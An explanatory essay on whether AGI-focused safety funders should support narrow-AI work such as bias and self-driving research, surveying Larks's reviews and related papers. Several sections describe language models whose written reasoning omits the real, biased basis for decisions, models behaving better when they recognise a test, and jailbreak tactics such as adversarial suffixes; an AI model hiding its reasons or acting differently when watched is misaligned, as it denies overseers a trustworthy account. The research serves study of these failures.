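# Should AI safety funders pay for narrow-AI work that does not help align AGI?

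## The funding rule and the dispute over it

AI safety funders are donors, foundations and public bodies that pay for work to make artificial intelligence less dangerous. Some care mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. They fear that AGI could do enormous harm, up to human extinction, if nobody can get it to do what its makers intend. They often receive proposals about more immediate problems. An applicant might want to study why self-driving cars misjudge cyclists, test hiring software for racial bias, or work out what governments should do for people who lose their jobs to automation.

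Any of these projects might do good, but funding one leaves less money for AGI research, so funders need a way to decide. In 2018, a donor who publishes under the name Larks proposed a strict rule that such work is generally not worth supporting unless it also helps make AGI safe. Others would fund it anyway, because experts on today's AI may be taken seriously when they talk about AGI. Larks doubted that too, because of what people are willing to call AI.

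### Terms

A narrow AI system is built for one task or domain, such as driving a car or screening job applications. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts narrow AI with general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task. General-purpose AI is a less demanding category than AGI. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), distinguishes the two and counts several systems of the time as general-purpose.

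The distinction between narrow and general AI has become less clear in practice. When Larks wrote, hiring software was usually a narrow system. Developers now often adapt a general-purpose model to a single task, so a study of one hiring tool may also be a study of the same model that writes code and drafts legal letters.

Alignment means getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what the people responsible for it intend. Bengio and colleagues use a looser definition, in which a system is misaligned if it tends to act against human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, a community or society at large. By that definition, a hiring tool that marks down women is misaligned, and every project on bias is alignment work. A funder worried about AGI who used this definition would have a rule that excludes nothing.

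Domain work here means research or policy work on the harms of AI in one area of use, chiefly autonomous vehicles, bias and unemployment. Read-through is the degree to which a result from domain work also helps align AGI. The term comes from investment analysis, where analysts ask what one company's results imply for another. A method for noticing when a car's vision system faces a scene unlike anything in its training might have read-through, since an AGI will also meet situations that nobody trained it for, but a map of dangerous junctions would have none.

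### What Larks wrote in 2018

From 2016 to 2021, Larks published a yearly review comparing what AI safety organisations had produced with what they had spent, to guide other donors. The passage on domain work is only a few sentences long and appears among the 2018 review's remarks on method.

Larks first considers two approaches to AGI safety. Some researchers try to make present-day machine-learning systems safer because they think AGI will grow out of these systems and that only work on them can provide feedback on their ideas. Others reason directly about superintelligent systems. Larks was unsure how to compare the value of the two approaches, so a project isn't ruled out just because it studies today's systems.

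Larks generally sees no importance in supporting work on the other topics that people often classify as AI safety "unless there is some direct read-through to AGI safety". This is a claim about where scarce donations should go, and one can accept it while thinking that biased software does real damage. In the comments on the review, one reader protested that Larks had treated bias as no problem. Another replied that bias might be bad, and worth somebody's time, but that it already gets plenty of attention from large companies and the press. Accepting the rule requires only this milder view, though Larks's own comments on bias were harsher.

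Larks next reports the credibility argument, which Larks had heard from other people and didn't endorse. According to this argument, domain work deserves funding because it gives the people who do it credibility on AGI. For example, a group might become expert on self-driving cars. Officials and the public think of self-driving cars as AI, so they come to see the group as AI experts and listen when it later speaks about AGI, which it cared about all along.

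In reply, Larks questions the middle of that chain. Larks suspects that once narrow AI has solved a domain, the domain "will cease to be viewed as AI". The group would then be expert in cars, and its opinion on AGI would carry no special weight. Computer scientists use the term "AI effect" for this tendency to stop counting a solved task as AI. Larks offers no evidence for this tendency in the passage and hedges twice ("somewhat sceptical", "I suspect").

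Larks would fund domain work only if it had read-through. Larks also raises credibility as a possible exception, but doubts it.

Larks also needs this reply less than most funders would. Elsewhere in the same review, Larks argues that useful policy on a technical subject has to wait for consensus among experts, such as leading machine-learning researchers at Google, Carnegie Mellon and Baidu. On this view, lobbying before then looks adversarial and may set the researchers against the whole cause, as Larks thinks happened with climate change. Anyone who believes this won't pay much for influence over officials, however long it lasts. A funder who thinks legislators matter more than Larks did should take the credibility argument more seriously, whether or not the AI effect is real. Legislators also have more to decide than they did in 2018. Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions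 have begun to write some of the companies' safety practices into law.

### How the position moved between 2017 and 2021

The 2017 review contains the assumption behind the later rule, though it has no separate discussion of cars, bias or jobs. Larks judged organisations almost entirely by their papers, partly because papers are easier to measure than outreach, and partly because Larks expected progress to come from persuading AI researchers through good technical work. Larks gave little weight to popular and political campaigns.

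A remark in the 2017 review goes further than the 2018 passage. Larks withholds much of the credit from papers that improve "local" safety without addressing the big problems, on the grounds that such work probably speeds up the arrival of unsafe human-level AI. If that's right, a grant for safer cars could do harm as well as use up money. But Larks names no papers in this category and barely argues for the claim, and it's hard to see how it would apply to a study of unemployment.

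In 2019 Larks put more weight on what would happen without the donor. Safety results, Larks wrote, are less attractive to fund if ordinary AI research would produce them as a by-product, as with autonomous vehicles. This objection differs from the one about read-through. A technique that a car company needs for its own product might help a great deal with AGI and still be a poor use of a donor's money, because the company will pay for it. Larks also conceded that bias has at least some connection to value learning, the problem of getting a machine to learn what people want. In 2018 Larks had doubted that work on bias would even teach people much about alignment in practice.

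The AI-effect reply about solved domains was one remark in one year's review. It is missing from the 2019 discussion of near-term issues and from the corresponding passages in 2020 and 2021. Larks may have lost confidence in it, or may just have come across objections that seemed stronger, but continued to oppose most domain work without it.

The 2020 review discusses an argument related to the credibility one: work on near-term issues can introduce people to the wider risks of badly aligned AI. Larks called this a bad idea because it seemed "somewhat disingenuous" and could put off people who see that the near-term worries are weak. As evidence, Larks cited a paper that rebutted bad arguments about unemployment and, on that basis, rejected the precautionary principle for AI (roughly, hold a technology back until there is good reason to think it safe). Larks thought this conclusion would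 have been harder to reach if the bad arguments had been less widespread. Larks also said that near-term worries had led to harmful policies, with European privacy law as the main example, and raised the possibility that companies could use talk of AI ethics to deflect questions about AGI.

By 2021 Larks's tone was a little more balanced. Larks kept the charge of disingenuousness but no longer said flatly that the approach was a bad idea, and added that near-term work might create governance institutions that do something useful later. Larks still worried that the approach might keep sensible people away, and now also that it might attract "grifters". Larks also spelled out a theory that had been implicit since 2017, in which a growing share of AI researchers come to care about safety and choose to adopt safer techniques, with no role for politicians, governments or voters. Larks admitted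 that this theory had weak spots, including China.

The charge of disingenuousness applies only to a funder who thinks bias is a trivial problem and pays for bias research to draw researchers into AGI work. A funder who thinks unfair hiring matters, and would also be glad if some of the researchers went on to work on AGI, isn't deceiving anyone. Whether funding bias research puts people off depends on who they are. Larks had in mind technically minded sceptics, but a researcher who has spent ten years on discrimination might well be put off by a refusal to fund such work.

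### What "near-term" covers

Both sides of this dispute lean on the words "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the pair runs together four separate choices about what to study:

- **Capabilities:** the AI systems of today, or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** effects on society now, or effects far into the future.
- **Certainty:** problems that researchers understand fairly well, or speculative ones.
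- **Extremity:** harms of any size, or mainly very large ones.

Each is a spectrum, and a project can sit at different points on different spectrums. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of injustice from current algorithms, which may lead to inequality that lasts for generations. They worry that researchers neglect such cases because neither camp sees them as its own.

They also think the labels lead people to misread each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon.

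Larks reviewed this paper in 2020 and wasn't persuaded. Larks wrote that labels exist to summarise, and that Etzioni would have done better to trust the stereotype, since anyone who thinks of Bostrom as "long-term" won't suppose that his argument depends on superintelligence being imminent. Larks has a point about that example. Larks also dismissed the inequality case as plainly a short-term concern, which seems less convincing. If an effect that lasts for generations counts as short-term, the word no longer refers to time and means something like "not about advanced AI".

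It matters more to a funder that the four choices don't include read-through, meaning whether the work helps align AGI. Research on a present-day system, with immediate and well-understood harms of modest size, is near-term on all four and could still produce a technique that helps align AGI. An essay on how AGI might redraw national borders is much more long-term and might do nothing for alignment. So a funder who turns down whatever looks near-term is misapplying Larks's rule.

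The four choices help explain why two funders can read the same proposal and disagree about it. Prunkl and Whittlestone see a tension between wanting problems one can be sure about and wanting problems that are as large as possible, and they suspect it causes much of the disagreement. Moral views also matter, since someone who thinks we owe most to the worst off, or to people already alive, has reason to fund work on bias whatever happens with AGI. Funders may also disagree about how fast AI will progress and whether anyone can do useful work on a problem so far ahead of time. Prunkl and Whittlestone illustrate doubt about such early work by quoting the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who in 2015 compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a comparison that is much less convincing today.

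### The same complaint from the other side

Researchers on present harms also complain about funding. They argue that concern with unlikely catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting, many of them in marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They also describe an argument that engineers make against AI ethics, which they call the scoping argument. It holds that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a system, which is fairly close to a complaint about read-through.

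Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, likewise describe a struggle over scarce attention and funding. They collected 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety, had a language model score how far each one engages with the other field, and classed 95.4% as "disengagement". Most of these papers are probably silent about the other field rather than hostile to it, since a paper that never mentions it gets the lowest engagement score. They classed only 32 papers as outright confrontation.

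Co-authorship shows a similar gap. Across 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. That figure probably overstates the separation, because they used keywords to sort the camps, and just over half of the researchers with two or more papers came out as mixed. But if the two fields read each other's work and collaborate this little, a reputation in one may not count for much in the other. That would weaken the credibility argument, at least when the audience is other researchers rather than officials.

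Domain work also doesn't have to be accepted or rejected as a whole. The 2025 edition of the international report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues left these out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. They kept the effects on jobs, which Larks would have put in the same category as bias.

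### What the funder has to settle

A funder considering one of these proposals faces a series of questions, and an early answer can change how much the later questions matter.

1. Would the results help align AGI? If they clearly would, the proposal passes Larks's test and competes with other alignment research on ordinary terms.
2. If they wouldn't, is there some other reason to pay? The work might serve existential safety, which means preventing AI from causing extinction or comparable harm by any route, alignment or otherwise. Or the funder might just want fewer road deaths.
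3. Would somebody do the same work about as soon without the grant? This is the question of replaceability.
4. Does domain work in fact earn its authors a hearing on AGI, and with whom?
5. If it does, do they keep that hearing once machines do the task reliably and people stop calling it AI?
6. Where have other funders drawn the line, and what were they trying to achieve?
7. With all of that on the table, does the proposal beat the best alternative grant, the most valuable other use the funder has for the same money?

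## How to judge whether narrow-AI research helps align AGI

Larks would fund narrow-AI work that carries over to AGI safety, but doesn't explain in the 2018 passage how to recognise it. Almost any applicant can claim that their work carries over, since every study of bias counts as alignment under a loose enough definition. Funders need a stricter test that doesn't rule out work that would help.

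### A procedure for checking read-through

The procedure below is meant to help people apply Larks's phrase to a specific proposal. It doesn't come from any funder's guidelines.

1. Name the failure in an AGI that the result bears on. "Makes AI safer" is too vague to check. "The system gives acceptable reasons for a decision it made on other grounds" is specific enough.
2. Name what would transfer. It could be a method for changing systems, a tool for measuring them, a theory or an engineering practice. The finding that one hiring tool marks down women mostly stays with that tool, even if the way of finding it out is useful elsewhere.
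3. Say what changes in a more capable system. Some techniques work only while the model fails to notice a test, or while people can still recognise a wrong answer.
4. Ask for a test on a current general-purpose model, preferably outside the original domain. The applicant should say beforehand what result would count against transfer.
5. Check that the result isn't merely a gain in capability. Bigger models make fewer mistakes of many kinds, and companies will pay for bigger models anyway.

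Plenty of domain work fails immediately. For example, it's hard to name any misaligned behaviour in an AGI that comparing retraining schemes for lorry drivers would help prevent. An applicant can give the first three answers in a page. The test costs money, so it may make sense for funders to pay for it alone before committing to the rest.

The result does not depend on the researcher's motive. A proposal can pass even if the researcher has never thought about AGI, and frequent mentions of AGI do not guarantee that it will pass. Funders apply the procedure to one proposal at a time, whereas the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored whole research areas.

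### Bias questions and hidden reasons

The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) is a set of questions that test language models for social biases. In one example, two women are on a conference panel. One uses a wheelchair and the other has blonde hair, and the question is which woman knew the material she was supposed to present. The text doesn't give the answer, so a model that picks either woman may be relying on a stereotype.

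This looks like the kind of work Larks would turn down. But in 2023 Turpin and colleagues used a variant with 2,592 questions to study whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it often writes out before answering, reflects its real reasons. As Luo, Nahian and colleagues recount in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), Turpin's team found that stereotypes sometimes influenced the answer without appearing in the chain of thought.

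Developers hope to supervise capable models partly by reading their reasoning, which won't work if a model bases its answer on one reason and writes down another. This is the relevant AGI failure, and the method for measuring it transfers to AGI work. Researchers give the model two inputs that differ in one detail, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions the detail. Demographic details suit this test because researchers can usually change them without changing anything else.

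Luo and colleagues reproduce an example from Matton and colleagues (2025), who asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. Over 100 runs, the model preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When Matton and colleagues swapped the genders, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills and age, but never gender.

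Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested the idea in a more realistic setting. They gave models résumés that differed only in cues to race or gender, such as the name, and asked whether to interview the candidate. When the prompt included little context, instructions not to discriminate kept bias near zero. Then they added a company's name, location and culture description, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the same instructions, the models now consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%.

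Keyword searches and a review by another model found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason before answering. Its decision flipped on 63 résumés when the demographic cue changed, but it never mentioned the cue in its reasoning. Karvonen had a grant from Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders of AI safety research, so AI safety money has already supported some work on hiring bias.

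The problem extends beyond bias. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes answer yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. Luo and colleagues added hints to factual questions, such as a remark that the user likes one of the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B mentioned the hint about 23% of the time and Gemma-4-12B 12%, after an adjustment for chance.

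Luo and colleagues also tried a remedy in which a second model deletes from the question whatever the first model's explanation didn't credit, and the first model answers again. On questions with planted hints, the correlation between what influenced the answer and what the explanation credited rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. On 100 BBQ questions, it rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma but barely changed for the same Qwen model. The bias questions are therefore still a useful test, because the remedy works less well on them than on planted hints.

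An AGI may have hidden reasons that nobody thought to look for, so a tool that needs a person to guess them first won't be enough. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the guessing. One language model reads a few applications and proposes details that might affect decisions. The system then writes versions of each application with and without a given detail and tests whether decisions flip more often in one direction than the other. If they do, and the tested model's reasoning cites the detail in no more than 30% of the flipped cases, the system reports a hidden bias.

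Arcuschin and colleagues ran this on seven models with 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They found the known race and gender biases again, along with new ones about Spanish fluency and formal writing. The effects were small, about three to five percentage points in hiring, and a third of the detected biases had confidence intervals that included zero. The models also often mentioned what influenced them. In 83% of the model-detail pairs where they reported no hidden bias, the reason was that the model had cited the detail.

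There are two reasons to be careful about extending these findings to AGI. First, Karvonen and Marks point out that a model can screen a résumé without reasoning in text and make up a justification afterwards, whereas a harder task may force it to write down its real reasoning. The hiring results may therefore understate how useful written reasoning would be for catching a complicated plot, though they remain worrying for subtler sabotage, such as choosing poor settings for an experiment. Second, all these methods change something in the input, and an AGI's long-term aims might not be there. Researchers could still vary cues that suggest somebody is watching and see whether behaviour changes.

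An applicant would have a strong case for AGI-safety money to build that test, but not to measure the same hiring gap in another industry. An employer or a regulator might well want that measurement, though.

### From word vectors to erasing concepts

The tool in the BBQ work finds hidden influences. Another line of bias research tries to remove them from inside the model.

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings lie close together. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues studied an embedding with 300 numbers per word that Google researchers had trained on news articles. Arithmetic on such vectors solves analogies. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between those for "king" and "queen", but also to the difference between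 those for "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a single direction in the space captures much of this gender information. If g is a vector of length one in that direction, then

w − (w·g)g

removes the gender component from a word's vector w. They wanted to do this to words like "nurse", so that it would be equally far from "he" and "she", and leave words like "queen" alone.

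This doesn't guarantee that the information is gone, since other directions may carry some of it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee against linear classifiers, which decide by adding up weighted features. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a concept exactly when all the groups defined by that concept have the same average vector. The proof relies on convex measures of error, for which a linear classifier's average error on a group is at least its error on the group's average vector. If all the groups have the same average, the classifier gives the same output for each average, so it can't beat a constant guess.

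They then derived the edit that achieves this while changing the vectors as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Here E[X] is the average vector and W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result. Belrose and colleagues used it to reduce gender bias in BERT, an early language model. They also applied it at every layer of larger language models to measure how much those models rely on parts of speech. That use had nothing to do with fairness, and by then the technique had become a general way to test what information a model uses.

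Karvonen and Marks thought the older erasure methods fitted current language models poorly, partly because they need densely labelled data. They used a simpler edit. They averaged a model's internal activity over inputs that signalled each group, and took the direction u between the two averages. During use, they replaced each internal vector v with

v − (v·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. Set b to zero and this is the 2016 formula. It cut hiring bias to below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%, on four open models. The directions came from short invented scenarios but also worked on real résumés, and even when a college affiliation was the only cue to race. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

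Bias research probably contributed less to AGI alignment here than the order of the papers suggests. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the idea of meaningful directions from earlier work on analogies. Other researchers have since used similar directions to make models more honest or to stop them refusing requests. Karvonen and Marks took their version of the edit from a paper on refusal, so work on general model behaviour also helped work on bias.

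Still, this research is relevant to aligning AGI. If researchers could erase a model's representation of being under test, they could see whether its good behavior depends on that representation. But examples become harder to get as models become more capable. It's much harder to collect labelled examples of a deception that people can't detect than to write pairs of texts that differ in gender.

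The mathematical guarantee also has gaps, and a nonlinear network might still recover an erased concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing (2026)*, which still uses LEACE as its main eraser, distinguishes between making averages equal across a whole dataset and making them equal within each category of a task. For example, men and women could have the same average vector overall while qualified men and qualified women have different ones. Researchers who propose erasing a dangerous concept should state which guarantee they offer.

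### Safety arguments from cars and other machines

Sometimes a way of working transfers. Engineers in nuclear power, offshore oil and rail write a document called a safety case, and so do makers of self-driving cars. They start with the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, then break it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. An independent reviewer then looks for weaknesses.

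AI developers and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute have adapted the format to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The top claim might be that a model won't help anyone cause a disaster. To support that claim, the developer could argue that the model lacks the necessary skills, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. The relevant AGI failure is a developer releasing a dangerous system because nobody had to write down why it was safe.

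The format has transferred better than the evidence usually used in it. A carmaker can restrict a vehicle to certain roads, speeds and weather, and can point to crash records. Some safety-critical machines kill fewer than one person per billion hours of operation. Nobody can gather that kind of record for a catastrophe that must not happen even once, and a general-purpose model has no equivalent of a list of approved roads. Unlike a car, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test.

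A funder could ask for a complete safety case for one claim about one current model, and pay somebody else to attack it. This work can't be mistaken for a capability gain, because the document doesn't make the model more capable. The weakness is that the main evidence of transfer is adoption, which shows that people find the format useful but not that the arguments written in it are sound. Paying for another carmaker's safety case would help only if it tackled a problem that frontier AI shares.

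### Separating safety from capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) offer a way to do the procedure's last check with numbers. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as progress on safety. They suspected that many safety benchmarks make this easy, because a more capable model would score better on them without any work on safety.

They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They standardised the scores and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as the capability score. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated how closely each safety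 ranking matched the capability ranking.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long passages, used in research on overseeing AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgement | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, answer stated in the text | Mostly reading comprehension | 76.8% |
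| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, answer not stated | Stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. This is a problem for a funder who relies on labels, because the main bias benchmarks were fairly separate from capability but the standard measures of alignment with human preferences were not.

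One version of the BBQ benchmark tests reading comprehension, because the text states the answer. The other leaves the answer out and tests whether the model fills the gap with a stereotype. Ren and colleagues complain that developers, including Google DeepMind, have nonetheless reported results from the reading version as safety results. An applicant who promises better BBQ scores should say which version they mean.

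Ren and colleagues also set out verbal arguments for and against each research area, and found that these predicted the measurements badly. One argument against work on bias was that smarter models will understand racism, so we can just tell them to avoid it. Karvonen and Marks later found that such instructions easily stop working. The poor record of verbal arguments is a reason not to rely too heavily on the written answers in the procedure above, and the main reason to insist on a test.

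A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, let alone that it matters for AGI. Nor does a high correlation make all work on a benchmark worthless, because the correlation is calculated across different models. If a researcher uses a method to make one model more truthful without making it more capable, that is progress, even on TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular, but a funder can make holding it fixed a condition of the grant.

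The numbers are old. The most capable model in the published sample of scores was Mixtral 8x22B, from 2024, and developers have changed how they train models a good deal since then. Ren and colleagues recommend recalculating the correlations as methods change, so a funder should ask for figures from current models and treat the table as an illustration.

### When the transfer was weak

Work can pass the capability check and still do little for AGI. In the 2010s, researchers found that changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make a classifier mistake one object for another. Many then trained classifiers on altered images so that they would resist such changes. Ren and colleagues examined 63 of these classifiers under an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Resistance to the attack had a correlation of −41.8% with ordinary accuracy,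 so it wasn't a by-product of capability.

It was also motivated by a plausible AGI failure. An advanced system that learns to satisfy a network that scores its behaviour could end up exploiting that network's mistakes, much as an attacker exploits a classifier's. A reviewer at the time could reasonably have been impressed.

Hardening an image classifier protects it against small changes, measured pixel by pixel. Someone trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon can change much more, by rewriting the whole request, inventing a story or pretending to be a chemistry teacher. A classifier's resistance to faint noise therefore gives little reason to expect a chatbot to resist these tactics. This argument is based on what the defence covers, not on a measurement of how much transferred.

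Attacks on image classifiers carried over to language models better than the defences did. One attack on language models adds a string of text to a request, chosen using the model's gradients, which show how small changes in the input affect the output. Ren and colleagues call it a direct analogue of the pixel attack. So a grant for finding faults in image classifiers might have produced more work that applied to language models than a grant for fixing them.

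### Leech's estimate of what academia contributes

These cases can't show how much ordinary research helps overall, because they are only a few examples from a large field. Gavin Leech tried to estimate the total in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). Leech was a doctoral student at the time and declared this as a conflict of interest.

Leech compared the AGI-safety community around effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, with academic computer scientists working on AI. Leech put the number of academics at 84,000 to 103,000. Counts of the safety community varied with the method. About 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, 37 of them full-time researchers as far as Leech knew. Larks's 2019 review covered about 110 researchers, and a mailing list had 400 members, nearly all junior.

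Most of their work has nothing to do with AGI, so Leech multiplied the headcount by a relevant share:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI work that goes into capabilities, and CS is the fraction of that capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety. S is the share of academic AI work that goes directly into short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety. Leech then applied an 80% discount, so a unit of relevant academic work counts for a fifth as much as a unit of work aimed at AGI.

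Leech concluded that academia's contribution is at least of the same order of magnitude as the dedicated community's, but was confident only that the contribution was notable, not in the specific figure, and warned readers not to trust the model's average outputs.

The argument relies mainly on the size of academia, which is enough to support it unless the discount is very large. With 84,000 academics and an 80% discount, a relevant share of about 0.7% is enough to match 110 dedicated researchers, and 2.4% matches 400, both of which are low thresholds. With a 99% discount, the required shares rise to 13% and 48%, which are hard to believe.

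Critics disputed the discount. Buck, a commenter, thought there was about a 30% chance that Leech was right about the relative contributions, but that alignment probably needs people who are deliberately trying to solve it. Buck guessed that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work by value. Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions, including adversarial training, the broad technique that also hardened the image classifiers. Buck replied that those nine came from two decades of academia, while Leech credited the small community with two more important ones in a single recent year. Another commenter said that nobody would call animal welfare well funded just because so many academics study animals.

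Leech accepted some of this, and had already conceded in the post that the relevant share could be near zero if short-term and long-term safety are really separate problems. The estimate is also an average across tens of thousands of people, most of whom no AGI funder would consider supporting, which matters more to a funder than to Leech. Even if the average academic contributes almost nothing to alignment, one with a method for finding hidden reasons might contribute a lot. The estimate is a good reason to consider academic proposals, which Leech thought should include parts of algorithmic fairness, but funders would still have to read the proposals to judge them.

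### If advanced AI arrives as many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the distinction we have drawn so far between AGI and the narrow systems that domain researchers study. He argues that people who worry about superintelligence tend to imagine a single mind with its own goals, whereas AI research produces systems that perform tasks. Translation is one of his examples of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe.

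In Drexler's model, AI gradually automates the tasks that make up AI research itself, so development speeds up without any single agent having to rewrite its own code. The collection of AI services grows until it eventually covers nearly everything people want done, including creating new services. Such a collection would be as general as an AGI, and Drexler concludes that AGI agents would "offer no compelling value" beyond it.

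If Drexler is right, Larks's rule excludes much less. Making each service reliable within its limits would be a large part of making advanced AI safe, so a study of how to keep a driving system to its task would be directly relevant. But Drexler accepts that services could still help bad actors, make addictive products or speed up the creation of dangerous agents. He also says that his model would make an AGI easier to control but wouldn't solve the control problem.

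Drexler's model was partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, and only some of the forecast has come true. AI now does a growing share of AI research, much as he expected. But the systems doing it are mostly general-purpose models, which companies run as agents on long tasks with many steps. Customers evidently do value a system that can take a broad instruction and work out the rest.

Many AI services that look separate run on the same model. In Arcuschin and colleagues' experiments, the same seven models acted as recruiters, loan officers and admissions officers, and only the prompt and the applications changed. This weakens Drexler's case that each service can have its own limits, because a fault in a shared model may appear in every service that uses it. It also makes a study of a hiring tool built on such a model more relevant to aligning AGI than a study of a purpose-built résumé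 filter. A funder should therefore find out what kind of model a product is built on before deciding that a proposal is only about hiring.

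## Reasons to fund the work that do not depend on alignment

Judging a project by whether it helps align AGI makes sense if misaligned AGI is the main way AI could cause a catastrophe. Some people who worry about extinction think other routes matter as much or more, and at least one of these people rates fairness research above much of the work that alignment funders pay for. Others don't accept that projects should be judged by their relevance to AGI.

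### Alignment and existential safety

*Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (Andrew Critch, 2020) scored ten fields for students and researchers considering a move into one. Critch had spent two years on a research agenda about extinction risk from AI, and had come to think it a mistake to treat "alignment" and "existential safety" as near-synonyms, because AI that does what its owners want could still contribute to a catastrophe.

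Most alignment research, as Critch describes it, deals with one person and one AI system, but the world will contain many of both. Two rival armies could each have an AI that does exactly what the army's generals ask, and still fight a war that nobody survives. Critch thought alignment researchers were putting off this kind of problem, much as AI researchers had once put off alignment.

Critch mainly hopes that technical research will support governance demands, his term for social and political pressure on companies to make AI do or avoid something. Suppose the public wants automated decisions to be fair, and companies answer that nobody knows how to build such a system. That sounds reasonable if the necessary technique is ten years away, and legislators may drop the demand. But it sounds like an excuse once researchers have published a technique that works, and even more so once one company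 adopts it, because its competitors could evidently do the same. Critch adds that researchers mustn't exaggerate how complete their solutions are, since the pressure works only if people can believe them.

Companies already face demands for fairness, and Critch thinks that work on meeting those demands makes governing AI in general look more legitimate. In this way, a fairness researcher could help prevent extinction without finding anything that helps align an AGI.

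Critch calls his scores entirely subjective. They are out of ten, and a high neglect score means that a field gets little attention.

| Field | What it studies | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Making AI's reasoning understandable | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
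| Computational social choice | Making group decisions with algorithms | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | Making automated decisions fair | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding damage in the course of a task | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training AI agents that interact | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
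| Preference learning | Learning what people want | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | Coping with situations unlike the training data | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Larks's rule would rank the fields very differently. A method that helps a car notice an unfamiliar scene arguably has read-through, but it belongs to a field that Critch scored at 1. Critch reasoned that companies need reliable products and will pay for them anyway, so extra research mainly leads them to release AI sooner. Preference learning is close to the core of alignment, but Critch expected companies to use it mostly to model consumers in order to sell them things. He extended this objection to alignment research in general, because he argued that progress there would bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave less time for treaties about them.

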